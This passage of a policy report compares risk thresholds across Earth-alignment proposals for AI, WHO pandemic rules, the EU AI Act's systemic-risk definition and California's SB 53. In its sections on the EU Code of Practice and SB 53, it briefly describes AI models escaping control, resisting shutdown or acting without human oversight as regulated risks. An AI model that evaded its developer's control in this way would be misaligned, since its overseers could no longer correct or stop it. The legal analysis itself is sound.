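- AI supports social cohesion, trust and access to reliable information.

Gaffney and colleagues ask governments and bodies such as the United Nations to consider officially labelling AI "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" if it could foreseeably threaten the stability of the Earth system. They also want mandatory environmental reporting that extends to a company's business model. They say companies should reduce their total carbon and ecological footprints even as they expand, and consider whether AI funded by advertising is compatible with lower consumption. They want investors to make Earth alignment a condition of funding.

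The proposed risk label is hard to apply because Gaffney and colleagues' principle does not specify how large a foreseeable threat must be. An AI model that helped to find the 500-million-barrel oil field would fail the first criterion by obstructing the move away from fossil fuels, but burning all that oil would raise atmospheric CO2 by less than 0.03 ppm. A regulator could reasonably call the model misaligned and still doubt that it threatened the stability of the planet. The other two criteria widen the test further, since a chatbot that ran entirely on clean power could fail it by spreading misinformation.

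In *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health*, published in The Lancet Planetary Health in March 2026, Creutzig, Denton and colleagues sort the dangers of AI into social, planetary and safety domains. They argue that problems in one domain can worsen those in another, so governments should coordinate action across all three. They propose regulating data, energy and compute (the processing power AI requires), limiting agentic AI, which acts with little human supervision, and rewarding social media algorithms that reduce polarisation. The abstract gives no figures for these dangers or proposals.

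Creutzig and colleagues propose governing AI as a global commons, a shared resource that needs common rules. The comparison works well for energy, because CO2 from one country's data centres uses up room in the shared atmosphere, but less well for software, which a million people can copy without leaving less for anyone else. For software, the pursuit of monopoly power over AI, which is the reason Creutzig and colleagues give, is a stronger argument for common rules.

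O'Neill, Creutzig and colleagues say governments could cap the energy that data centres use or give developers a "compute budget". To guide those decisions, they suggest the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram with planetary boundaries as its outer ring and people's basic needs as its inner one. In their hypothetical example, AI improves health and education and reduces nutrient pollution, but worsens unemployment, water use and climate change. The diagram shows these trade-offs but not how to resolve them, and the proposal gives no level for either the cap or the budget.

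*AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, published in November 2025, is more optimistic. Galaz and colleagues drew on a review of more than 8,500 studies and focus mainly on AI as a research method, for example to detect approaching tipping points or manage fresh water. They ask researchers to make AI less wasteful and companies to look beyond carbon to biodiversity and ocean acidification. They make their firmest requests to public agencies, asking them to set water-efficiency standards for cooling, require environmental impact assessments and make companies use only renewable energy.

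The renewable-energy rule comes closest to a number in their recommendations, since it amounts to 100%. It would restrict the source of a company's power but not the amount, so a company could comply while its electricity use doubled every year. Google DeepMind paid for the workshop, research assistance and layout, and two of the authors work there. One author of the Earth alignment paper works for Microsoft, and another has received funding from Google DeepMind. Both publications disclose these links. The links are a reason to look closely at how far the publications' demands on companies go, but they are not evidence that the funders shaped those demands.

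### Dividing a global limit among companies

The 350 ppm limit describes the whole atmosphere, so a regulator could not derive a company's allowance from it unless somebody first decided how to divide the remaining emissions. For CO2 none remain, because the concentration is already 76 ppm over the limit, which represents about 590 billion tonnes that people would have to remove. A looser target, an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, also leaves little to divide. Deng and colleagues project that by 2029 the world will have used up the emissions that target allows.

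Suppose governments nevertheless agreed to allow 20 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions in a given year, for a population of 8 billion. An imaginary AI company has 200 million customers and produces 0.05% of the world's economic output. In the reference year for past emissions, it was still small and caused 0.005% of total emissions. Three common ways of dividing the 20 billion tonnes would give the company very different budgets.

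| Sharing rule | Calculation | Company's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | Each person gets 2.5 tonnes, and each customer assigns 1% of it to the company | 5 million tonnes |
| Historical share | 0.005% of 20 billion tonnes | 1 million tonnes |
| Economic value | 0.05% of 20 billion tonnes | 10 million tonnes |

If the company emits 6 million tonnes, it is within its budget under the economic rule but over it under the other two, even though the climate is the same in every row.

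Each rule favours somebody. Equal shares treat people alike, but someone still has to decide that AI gets 1%, and a company that serves a few scientists would get almost nothing. The historical rule protects established polluters and gives a start-up founded last year no budget. Some people use history in the opposite way and give less to those who have emitted most. The economic rule rewards growth. If the company doubled its share of world output, its budget would double to 20 million tonnes and everyone else's would shrink.

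Researchers have studied this problem outside AI, in absolute environmental sustainability assessment, which compares the environmental impact of a product or industry with its share of a planetary limit. *UNCASExt* (2026), a paper on methods for such assessments, cites work on ethical principles for sharing and a proposal based on decent living standards. A rule based on need would require deciding which uses of AI people need, which is at least as contentious as choosing a reference year.

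The boundary for novel entities is an exception. Its limit is zero untested releases, so every company's share is also zero, whichever sharing rule governments prefer. Regulators could apply this boundary to an AI-designed chemical without deciding what shares are fair, although they would still have to decide what counts as adequate testing.

A government could tax CO2 emissions, or cap the total and sell permits, instead of setting a budget for each company. O'Neill and colleagues favour caps and taxes partly because these can restrain the rebound effect. Politicians would still have to choose the level of the tax or cap, and Kunkel and colleagues think carbon prices have so far been too low to change behaviour in AI. They add that digital companies could evade even a multi-country pricing scheme by moving their operations to data centres elsewhere, and they propose stronger charges on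 the carbon in traded hardware and digital services.

### Boundaries in law and voluntary standards

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, but according to Kunkel and colleagues, its duties do not cover environmental harm from the use of AI. Gaffney and colleagues note that on 20 January 2025 the new US administration revoked a 2023 executive order on AI that had included environmental considerations.

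Kunkel and colleagues see more promise in the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which they think could cover the emissions customers cause by using a company's AI. For a developer that sells software to oil companies, those emissions might far exceed the ones from its own data centres. But a duty to report emissions does not limit them, so a company could disclose 50 million tonnes one year and 100 million the next without breaking the rule.

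Voluntary standards are weaker still. The Sustainability Awareness Framework, for instance, prompts software developers to ask how their product would change people's behaviour if many people used it, but leaves them to decide the answer. Kunkel and colleagues suggest that professional bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers could adopt commitments on the effects of AI's use.

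Neither they nor Larosa identifies any law or technical standard from 2025 or 2026 that holds AI to a planetary boundary. Larosa, who helped write the Earth alignment principle, concludes that it will be effective only if the international community endorses it.

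## Health emergencies on the scale of humanity

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an emergency over an infectious disease, but nobody has the authority to declare that damage to the planet, or harm from AI, has become a catastrophe for humanity. The Director-General's power comes from the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement on diseases that may cross borders. Since September 2025, the most serious kind of emergency under the regulations has been the "pandemic emergency". Its definition depends largely on how far a disease spreads and whether health systems can cope, and it contains no number of deaths.

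### From a national outbreak to a pandemic emergency

The amended regulations, annexed to the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), define an "event" as any manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, so a cluster of food poisoning in one town counts. The country concerned assesses the event and, if it may be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

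| Level | Conditions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| National event (not a term in the regulations) | Disease, or something that could cause it, with no sign of a possible PHEIC | The country concerned |
| PHEIC | An extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response | WHO's Director-General |
| Pandemic emergency | A PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions | WHO's Director-General |

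The Director-General must consult the affected country and consider the scientific evidence and the advice of an Emergency Committee of experts. Because a PHEIC must be extraordinary, a familiar disease may not qualify even if it kills many people. Malaria, which kills roughly 600,000 people a year, is not a PHEIC.

### The four conditions

A pandemic emergency must meet all four conditions. The first is wide geographical spread, to several countries and within them. The regulations give no minimum number of countries and do not require the disease to reach every continent, so an epidemic across West Africa could meet this condition. A few cases among travellers in each of twenty countries would not be enough, unless the risk of wider spread was high.

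Second, the disease must exceed the capacity of health systems in those countries to respond. Whether it does depends on the hospitals as well as the pathogen. If 5,000 patients needed oxygen at once, they would overwhelm a country that could treat 500 but not one that could treat 50,000. It is unclear from the wording whether health systems must be failing in all the affected countries or only some.

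The third condition is substantial social or economic disruption, including to international traffic and trade, with no monetary threshold. Governments' own measures, such as closing borders, may cause some of the disruption, so a strong response to a disease could help the disease qualify.

Finally, the emergency must require rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies. This is the only condition that describes a response rather than harm or spread. It would exclude a disease that each country could contain without much help.

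A high risk is enough to meet the criteria for spread, health-system capacity and disruption, so the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency while hospitals still have empty beds. Waiting for a certain number of deaths would delay action.

The disease must be communicable, but its origin does not matter. A pathogen designed with AI, the kind of danger that developers' biological thresholds are meant to address, would count just as one from bats would. A cyberattack that shut hospitals worldwide would not count, however many patients died.

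Declaring a pandemic emergency adds little to WHO's powers. The articles on international support and on temporary recommendations apply to any public health emergency of international concern, "including a pandemic emergency", and the recommendations are non-binding in both cases.

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, such as the United States. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the US rejection on 18 July, a day before the deadline. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claims that the new text would let WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. But the regulations define WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice". WHO's head also disputed the American account, according to Health Policy Watch's *US rejection of international rules on health threats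 is based on inaccuracies*.

### Ebola in 2026: international but not pandemic

On 17 May 2026 WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a PHEIC over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Laboratories had confirmed only ten cases, although health workers suspected 246 more. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives several reasons for treating the event as extraordinary. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment for this species of the virus. Two infected people had already travelled to the Ugandan capital, Kampala.

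Tedros also determined that the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency, which WHO (2026) called "the new and highest classification". The declaration explains how the epidemic met each condition for a PHEIC, but not which condition for a pandemic emergency it failed to meet. The unmet condition was most likely geographical spread. Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* reports that the Emergency Committee rated the risk as high nationally and regionally but low globally.

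The epidemic then grew to 11,613 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 November, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Kenya and Nigeria also had cases. In August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), Tedros again found that the epidemic did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency, and in November he kept it as a PHEIC. Almost half of the confirmed patients had died, but a high fatality rate in one country does not satisfy the condition on geographical spread.

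### When the whole world cannot regain control

Some researchers put biological disasters far worse than most pandemics in a separate category. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2017), in *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition*, described a global catastrophic biological risk as an event in which biological agents could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments, international bodies and the private sector could not control even by acting together. If unchecked, the event would cause great suffering, loss of life and lasting damage to governments, economies, social stability or global security. The definition covers agents that emerge naturally, escape from a laboratory or are released on purpose.

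Both this definition and the one for a pandemic emergency include a capacity test, but this one applies it to the world as a whole rather than to the health systems of the affected countries. Suppose a disease overwhelmed health systems in 12 countries until other countries supplied a vaccine that stopped it. WHO could declare a pandemic emergency, but the disease would not have been beyond collective control.

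The Johns Hopkins definition also covers more than human disease. The center's examples include threats to food supplies, so a fungus that destroyed the world's wheat could qualify. The fungus could not count as a pandemic emergency, because the regulations define disease as an illness that harms humans.

The main difficulty is that officials may not know whether they can control an outbreak until they have tried. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, in a commentary published with the definition, warned that such events "do not come with warning labels". He thought that if a biological event killed 100 million people in the next 50 years, there was a good chance that nobody would recognise its magnitude at the start. Palmer and co-authors added that fragile public health systems could turn an otherwise manageable risk into a catastrophic one. If governments closed their vaccine factories, more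 pathogens would fall within the definition even though the pathogens had not changed.

Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, use the same term for biological events of tremendous scale that could severely damage human civilisation and might jeopardise its long-term survival. Their definition does not require a loss of control, so it would probably include a pandemic that killed 500 million people before governments contained it. Under the Johns Hopkins wording, people could argue about whether that pandemic had ever been beyond governments' capability to control, since they eventually contained it.

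### Planetary health and the viability of civilisation

Disease is only one threat to health worldwide. In 2015 a commission set up by the Rockefeller Foundation and the medical journal The Lancet introduced the idea of planetary health. The foundation presented the commission's report as a call to protect the health of human civilisation and the natural systems it depends on.

*Safeguarding human health in the Anthropocene epoch* (Whitmee, Haines and colleagues, 2015) reports that life expectancy rose from 47 years in 1950–1955 to 69 years in 2005–2010, even as people were degrading the natural systems that support them. The commission's explanation is that people have been "mortgaging the health of future generations" for economic and development gains in the present.

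The two trends alone do not prove this. Medicine and trade might have made people less dependent on the ecosystems around them, in which case some of the expected harm to health would never occur. But rising life expectancy is not evidence that those ecosystems are safe either. Farmers can increase harvests for decades while draining an aquifer, and the death rate might not rise until the water runs out.

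Planetary health is too broad to serve as a threshold, since almost any lasting damage to nature could count. The narrower idea of "civilisational health viability" has three parts:

| Part | Example of failure | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Population survival | Deaths exceed births worldwide for years because of disease or hunger | Excess deaths and population size |
| Functioning health systems | Hospitals in most countries cannot provide emergency care or safe childbirth | Share of people who can get essential care |
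| Food, water and air | Harvests fail on several continents and reserves run out | Share of people with enough food, safe water and breathable air |

Natural systems matter to viability because they provide things like food, water and clean air. The death of the insects that pollinate crops might therefore threaten viability, while the extinction of a frog that plays no part in supplying these things would be a loss to planetary health but would not threaten viability.

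One way to judge whether a health emergency is on the scale of humanity is to ask whether outside help is available. Other countries can send doctors and medicines when one country's hospitals stop working, but if hospitals stop working in most countries at once, few countries can help and the failure threatens humanity as a whole. No institution has adopted this test, and it does not specify how many people must lose care or for how long. It would, however, distinguish the destruction of one country's health system from a worldwide collapse, which a count of deaths cannot do.

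### COVID-19 under the definitions

COVID-19 is the best-measured recent case, although its estimated death toll depends on the method. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. Excess deaths are deaths from all causes above the number predicted from past trends, so they include deaths from undiagnosed infections and disrupted care.

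The worst year of the COVID-19 pandemic was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths, 17.9% above the expected level, which implies about 58 million expected deaths. WHO puts 2020 at 6.2% above expectations, or roughly 3.6 million excess deaths. The two-year total of about 14 million is close to WHO's earlier estimate of 14.9 million, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million, reported in Global Issues' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19* (2022).

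| Definition | Does COVID-19 qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PHEIC | Yes | WHO declared one in January 2020 and ended it in May 2023 |
| Pandemic emergency | Almost certainly, had the term existed | Worldwide spread, overwhelmed hospitals, and severe disruption that required joint action |
| Global catastrophic biological risk (Johns Hopkins) | Disputed | Governments failed to stop the virus, but better coordination might have limited it |
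| 10 million deaths | Yes by excess deaths, no by reported deaths | 22.1 million or 7.0 million |
| A tenth of humanity | No | About 0.3% of the world's population |
| Loss of civilisational health viability | No | Care failed in many places, but the population survived and most essential supplies continued |

In January 2020 a PHEIC was the highest alarm available in international law, according to WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*. Almost all the known cases were then in China, so under the new rules WHO could have declared a pandemic emergency only on the basis of a high risk that the outbreak would get worse.

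Whether COVID-19 fits the Johns Hopkins definition depends on whether governments could have done more than they did. *For the Good of the Globe* attributes part of the harm to poorly coordinated international responses, which suggests that some of it was avoidable. It also judges the pandemic's impact as not very significant compared with the biological catastrophes that may still come. Yassif and colleagues similarly call COVID-19 a "warning shot".

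Whether a health emergency meets the threshold of 10 million deaths depends on which data are used. Counting every death by its certified cause would be more precise in principle, but most countries lack the records to do this. Of about 61 million deaths worldwide in 2023, WHO received meaningful information on the cause for only about 12 million. A rule based on certified deaths could therefore miss a catastrophe in the places with the weakest records.

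A worldwide total also does not show how evenly deaths were spread across countries. Global Issues reports that ten countries accounted for nearly 70% of the excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

### What a count of deaths misses

People who survive a pandemic may never fully recover. WHO found that in 2023, healthy life expectancy, the number of years a person can expect to live in good health, was still slightly below its 2019 level. Early deaths and lasting illness both lower this average, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from each.

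Health researchers measure death and illness on one scale with the disability-adjusted life year, which adds years lost through early death to years lived with illness, weighted by severity. If a disease killed nobody but took away a fifth of the health of 200 million people for five years, the loss would be 200 million healthy years, the same as if 5 million people each died 40 years early. A threshold based only on deaths would miss this loss. Comparing illness with death in this way depends on a disputed judgement about how bad each illness is.

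Some deaths from a collapse in care are easier to count. Down To Earth's *COVID-19* quotes WHO's view that strains on health care caused a high proportion of the indirect deaths behind the rise in 2021. Excess mortality includes these deaths if they occur during the period studied, but someone who missed a cancer test in 2020 might die in 2027, long after the period WHO's estimate covers.

The early death toll can also be a poor predictor of the final one. *No Place to Hide* describes how a severe pandemic could leave too few essential workers, break supply chains and cause famine. This wider collapse could kill far more people than the disease itself.

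Measures of health-system capacity can miss people who never reach a hospital. In the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 452 of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks to 17 November 2026 occurred outside treatment centres, so officials who tracked only occupied beds would have missed most of the deaths.

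## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

In the European Union's AI Act, "systemic risk" covers threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This is broader than WHO's highest alarm, which applies only to communicable diseases. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The definition sets no threshold for deaths, financial loss or environmental damage.

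In finance, systemic risk usually means the danger that one failure sets off others until the whole system breaks down. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) criticises the AI Act for tying the term to the capabilities of individual AI models, whereas finance research focuses on how the parts of a system interact.

### The parts of the definition

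The Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65), which is published with its other definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The definition applies to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| High-impact capabilities | The risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models |
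| Union market | The risk has a significant impact on the EU's market |
| Reach or harm | The impact comes from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
| Value chain | The effects can spread at scale through the products and services that use the model |

A model can meet the third requirement through either its reach or the listed harms, so one with 200 million European users might meet it through reach alone. There must still be some chance of harm, because the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, whereas Bostrom's categories do not include probability.

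The word "specific" in the first requirement is difficult to interpret, and Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. The strictest would cover only kinds of risk that weaker models do not pose. This would exclude most risks, since older models can also help with cyberattacks, for example. The loosest would cover any risk from a capability that the most advanced models have, including ordinary text generation. Under the middle reading, a risk is specific if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models. They conclude that this reading prevails, although they would prefer a more open one.

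Suppose a would-be attacker using an older model has a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen. A new model would pose a specific risk if it raised that chance to 5%, but not if it left it at 1%, however many people a successful attack might kill. The standard also rises as stronger models appear, so an older model can drop out of the category even if it is no safer than before.

Hacker and colleagues argue that the "Union market" requirement could refer only to economic effects, or could treat the market as a legal order that includes fundamental rights. They favour the broader reading but concede that the wording is ambiguous, and they want lawmakers to drop the requirement. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, has the same legal basis in market regulation but no such requirement for systemic risk.

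The choice of reading makes little difference for a large disaster, since anything that closed hospitals in several European countries would also disrupt trade. It matters more for harm with few economic effects, such as the extinction of a bird with no commercial value.

The Act's requirement that a systemic risk can spread through the value chain fits a hidden flaw in a model that 10,000 companies have built into their products. It fits less obviously when someone uses a chatbot to plan a single biological attack, because the harm spreads by infection. The Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act, still treats biological attacks as a systemic risk.

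### Why 10<sup>25</sup> operations do not measure harm

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A processor performing a quadrillion operations a second would need about 317 years to do that many, and 10,000 processors working together would need about 12 days.

This number is a proxy. Under recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, such thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model may be able to do more damage. If two developers each used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and only one removed dangerous biological information from its training data, the presumption would still apply to both models.

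Developers can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not make it a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, using a list of criteria, only one of which concerns computation.

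*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a possible candidate, a protein-design model trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold. The main legal doubt is whether ESM3 counts as general-purpose, because part of the Act's preamble seems to refer to models of human language. The paper responds that another part mentions biological weapons, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking more broadly. If ESM3 is not general-purpose, it cannot be classed as posing a systemic risk under the Act, however dangerous the proteins it could help design.

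The threshold also excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research on how developers could reach frontier capabilities while staying below the threshold, for example by adapting a smaller model or letting it compute for longer on each answer. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by requiring developers to update their risk reports if extra computation materially undermines their case that a model's risks are acceptable, but this duty applies only to models already in the category.

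### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must always assess four "specified" systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons easier to design or obtain.
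- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks. They list what could go wrong with their model, starting from five types of risk that repeat the interests in Article 3(65). They then examine each risk's nature and possible sources and decide whether it is systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the Union market that can spread through the value chain.

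For every risk they identify, companies must develop scenarios, estimate probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If not, they must restrict or withhold the model, or add safeguards and assess it again. The Code sets no common limit on deaths or damage. Each company defines and justifies its own criteria, so two companies could estimate the same chance of a million deaths and reach different decisions.

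The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Where a risk appears in the Code's lists may therefore matter more in practice than the Act's broad wording.

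### Where public health and the environment appear

Public health is one of the five types of risk, while the environment appears only among the examples. Neither is a specified risk in its own right.

| Part of the Code | Public health | Environment | Duty on signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five types of risk | Named | Not named | Use the types to compile a list of possible systemic risks |
| Examples of risks | Public mental health | The environment and non-human welfare | Draw on the examples when compiling the list |
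| Possible sources of risk | Not named | A vulnerable ecological environment | Take possible sources into account |
| Four specified risks | Covered only if one of the four causes the harm | Covered only if one of the four causes the harm | Always assess the four risks |
| Serious incidents | Serious harm to a person's health | Serious harm to the environment | Report within 15 days |

A signatory must therefore consider the environment but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to it. The signatory would then have no duty under the Code to estimate or limit environmental harm. Its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must still describe how it identified risks, so officials could question the omission.

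Public health has a stronger claim to be covered, but a threat to it can still fall outside the category of systemic risk. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong medical advice to millions of people. False answers generally become less common as models improve, so the risk may be lower in the most advanced models and not meet the requirement that it be specific to them. Hacker and colleagues see a narrow case for treating false answers in general as specific to these models, because a more capable model can make an error more convincing.

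### AI's energy use as a systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues argue that AI's environmental damage already qualifies as a systemic risk under the Act, because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water, and climate change affects the European economy. They also note that climate damage is hard to reverse.

One weakness in the argument is that Article 3(65) requires the risk to be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and electricity use is a result of building and running the model, not a capability. A company could halve its emissions by switching to cleaner power without changing what the model can do. Environmental damage that results from a capability fits the definition better, for example if a model helped someone design a pathogen that kills forests, but the specified biological risk probably covers that case already.

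Under the Code, each company also assesses the risks from its own model. If processors perform about 600 billion operations per joule, a training run at the 10<sup>25</sup>-operation threshold takes about 4.6 gigawatt-hours. At the world's average carbon intensity in 2025, that would cause about 2,000 tonnes of CO2, or roughly 0.001% of the emissions from data centres' electricity that year. Even if training and using the model took 100 times as much energy, its share would be about 0.1%. A company could therefore conclude that its own model poses no systemic risk to the climate.

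### What researchers had proposed in 2024

Before the Commission published the Code, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk and colleagues, 2024) offered a wider list. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 of the 1,781 documents they found, sorted the risks described in them into 13 categories and listed 50 possible sources of risk. They did not judge how plausible any risk was, and many of the documents had not been peer-reviewed.

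| Category in the taxonomy | Closest place in the 2025 Code |
|---|---|
| Control | Specified risk: loss of control |
| Warfare | Specified risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Security | Specified risk: cyber offence, for part of the category |
| Democracy; information | Specified risk: harmful manipulation, for part of each category |
| Fundamental rights | Type of risk |
| Environment; harms to non-humans; economy; discrimination; power | Examples of risks |
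| Irreversible change | A characteristic that can help to make a risk systemic |
| Governance | No direct equivalent |

The overlap does not prove that the Code's drafters followed the taxonomy, since both documents drew on the Act and its preamble. The environment was a category on the same level as warfare in the taxonomy, but in the Code it became an example that companies may examine and set aside.

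The taxonomy has no separate category for public health and covers engineered pathogens mainly under warfare. By contrast, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), an expert study based on the same legal definition, names public health in one of its four categories but leaves out the environment.

Uuk and colleagues also concluded that systemic risks tend to build up gradually, as climate change does. The Code can cover such risks, but one characteristic that helps make a risk systemic is "high velocity", meaning that harm could arrive faster than measures to contain it. Slow environmental damage would lack that characteristic, although it could have others, such as being difficult to reverse.

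### A serious incident can be a single death

The Act has a second category, the "serious incident", with a much lower threshold. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- A person's death or serious harm to their health
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- A breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
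- Serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough for an event to count as a "serious incident" under the Act. On the MIT grid, one death would be "substantial", two levels below catastrophic. If an AI system at a chemical plant released waste that destroyed life in a river, the environmental harm could also qualify, even if nobody fell ill. The Act does not specify how much of the river's life must be destroyed for the harm to be "serious".

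Under the Code, the deadline for a first report depends on the kind of harm. Companies have 2 days for serious disruption of infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. These periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved. The deadlines seem to reflect how quickly others need to act rather than how bad the harm is, since a breach that injures nobody has a shorter deadline than a death.

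A company must update its report to the AI Office if a serious incident, which can be a single death, materially undermines its reasons for considering a model acceptable. Such an incident could therefore lead to a new assessment of a risk to millions of people, although it is not automatically evidence of a systemic risk.

### Harm inside and outside Europe

Article 3(65) sets no minimum number of countries that must be harmed, so a disaster in a single country could pose a systemic risk if it significantly affected the EU's market. By contrast, one form of "widespread infringement", also defined in Article 3, must occur in at least three member states.

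The preamble suggests that the harm could be even smaller. *Recital 110* lists major accidents, the disruption of critical sectors and, in a passage quoted by Uuk and colleagues, a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city" as examples of systemic risk. A recital helps to interpret the law but cannot override its articles, so damage to a city would still have to meet the market requirement.

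The Act's definition of systemic risk has no upper limit, and human extinction would clearly harm society as a whole. But even a catastrophe across the entire EU might not count as global under other definitions. About 450 million people live in the EU, so if all of them died, the deaths would amount to less than a tenth of humanity.

Harm wholly outside Europe is harder to classify. Under Article 1, the Act aims to protect against harmful effects of AI "in the Union", and Article 3(65) requires an effect on the Union's market. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed 2 million people on another continent could count if it cut off Europe's supply of medicines, but the deaths alone would probably not be enough. Dropping the market requirement, as Hacker and colleagues propose, would strengthen the case for counting the deaths, although Article 1 would still support a focus on effects in Europe.

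For the four specified risks, the location of the harm rarely affects a company's duties. A company assesses its model before anyone knows where an attack might happen, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen in Peru could also help someone make one in France. Location matters more when the damage is tied to one place. If a data centre in South America drained an aquifer that 50,000 people relied on, with no effect on the European market, the harm would probably fall outside the definition.

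## Thresholds of deaths and damage in American AI law

In California and New York, a risk from an advanced AI model is "catastrophic" if the model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Two federal proposals from 2026 use the same figures to decide when the government may stop a model, but Congress had passed neither by early December 2026. The EU's AI Act sets no number of deaths for a systemic risk.

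### California's definition

California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk must meet every condition in this table:

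| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | The risk is foreseeable and material |
| Cause | A developer's creation, storage, use or release of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion |
| Number of events | The harm arises from a single incident |
| Pathway | The model does one of three listed things |

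A serious injury counts the same as a death, so a gas attack that killed 5 people and seriously injured 46 would pass the threshold, while one that killed 50 and injured nobody else would fall one person short.

The three pathways are:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
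- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both the casualties and one of the pathways, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as though any one were enough. A model that escaped its developer's control but posed no danger to people or property would not count as a catastrophic risk.

The pathways exclude some large disasters. If criminals directed a model step by step while it shut down a power grid, the attack would probably fall outside the second pathway because they were supervising the model. The EU's Code of Practice would cover the attack, because its category of cyber offence includes models that enable people to carry out attacks. A model that ran a chemical plant badly and killed 200 people might not count in California either. The deaths would resemble manslaughter, which is not on the list of crimes, and the model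 might never have evaded anyone's control.

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, and harm involving a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A third exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, regardless of how many deaths it might cause.

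### The single-incident rule

Suppose an AI agent steals $20 million from each of 60 banks. The total is $1.2 billion, but if each theft is a separate incident, none comes close to the threshold. An earlier version of the bill, described in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the 60 thefts would easily have fit those words. The final law does not define "incident". A court could treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but lawmakers removed the broader wording, which counts against that reading.

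The rule limits the number of events, but not how long the harm lasts or how far it spreads. If someone released an engineered virus once and it killed people on every continent for three years, all the deaths could arise from a single incident.

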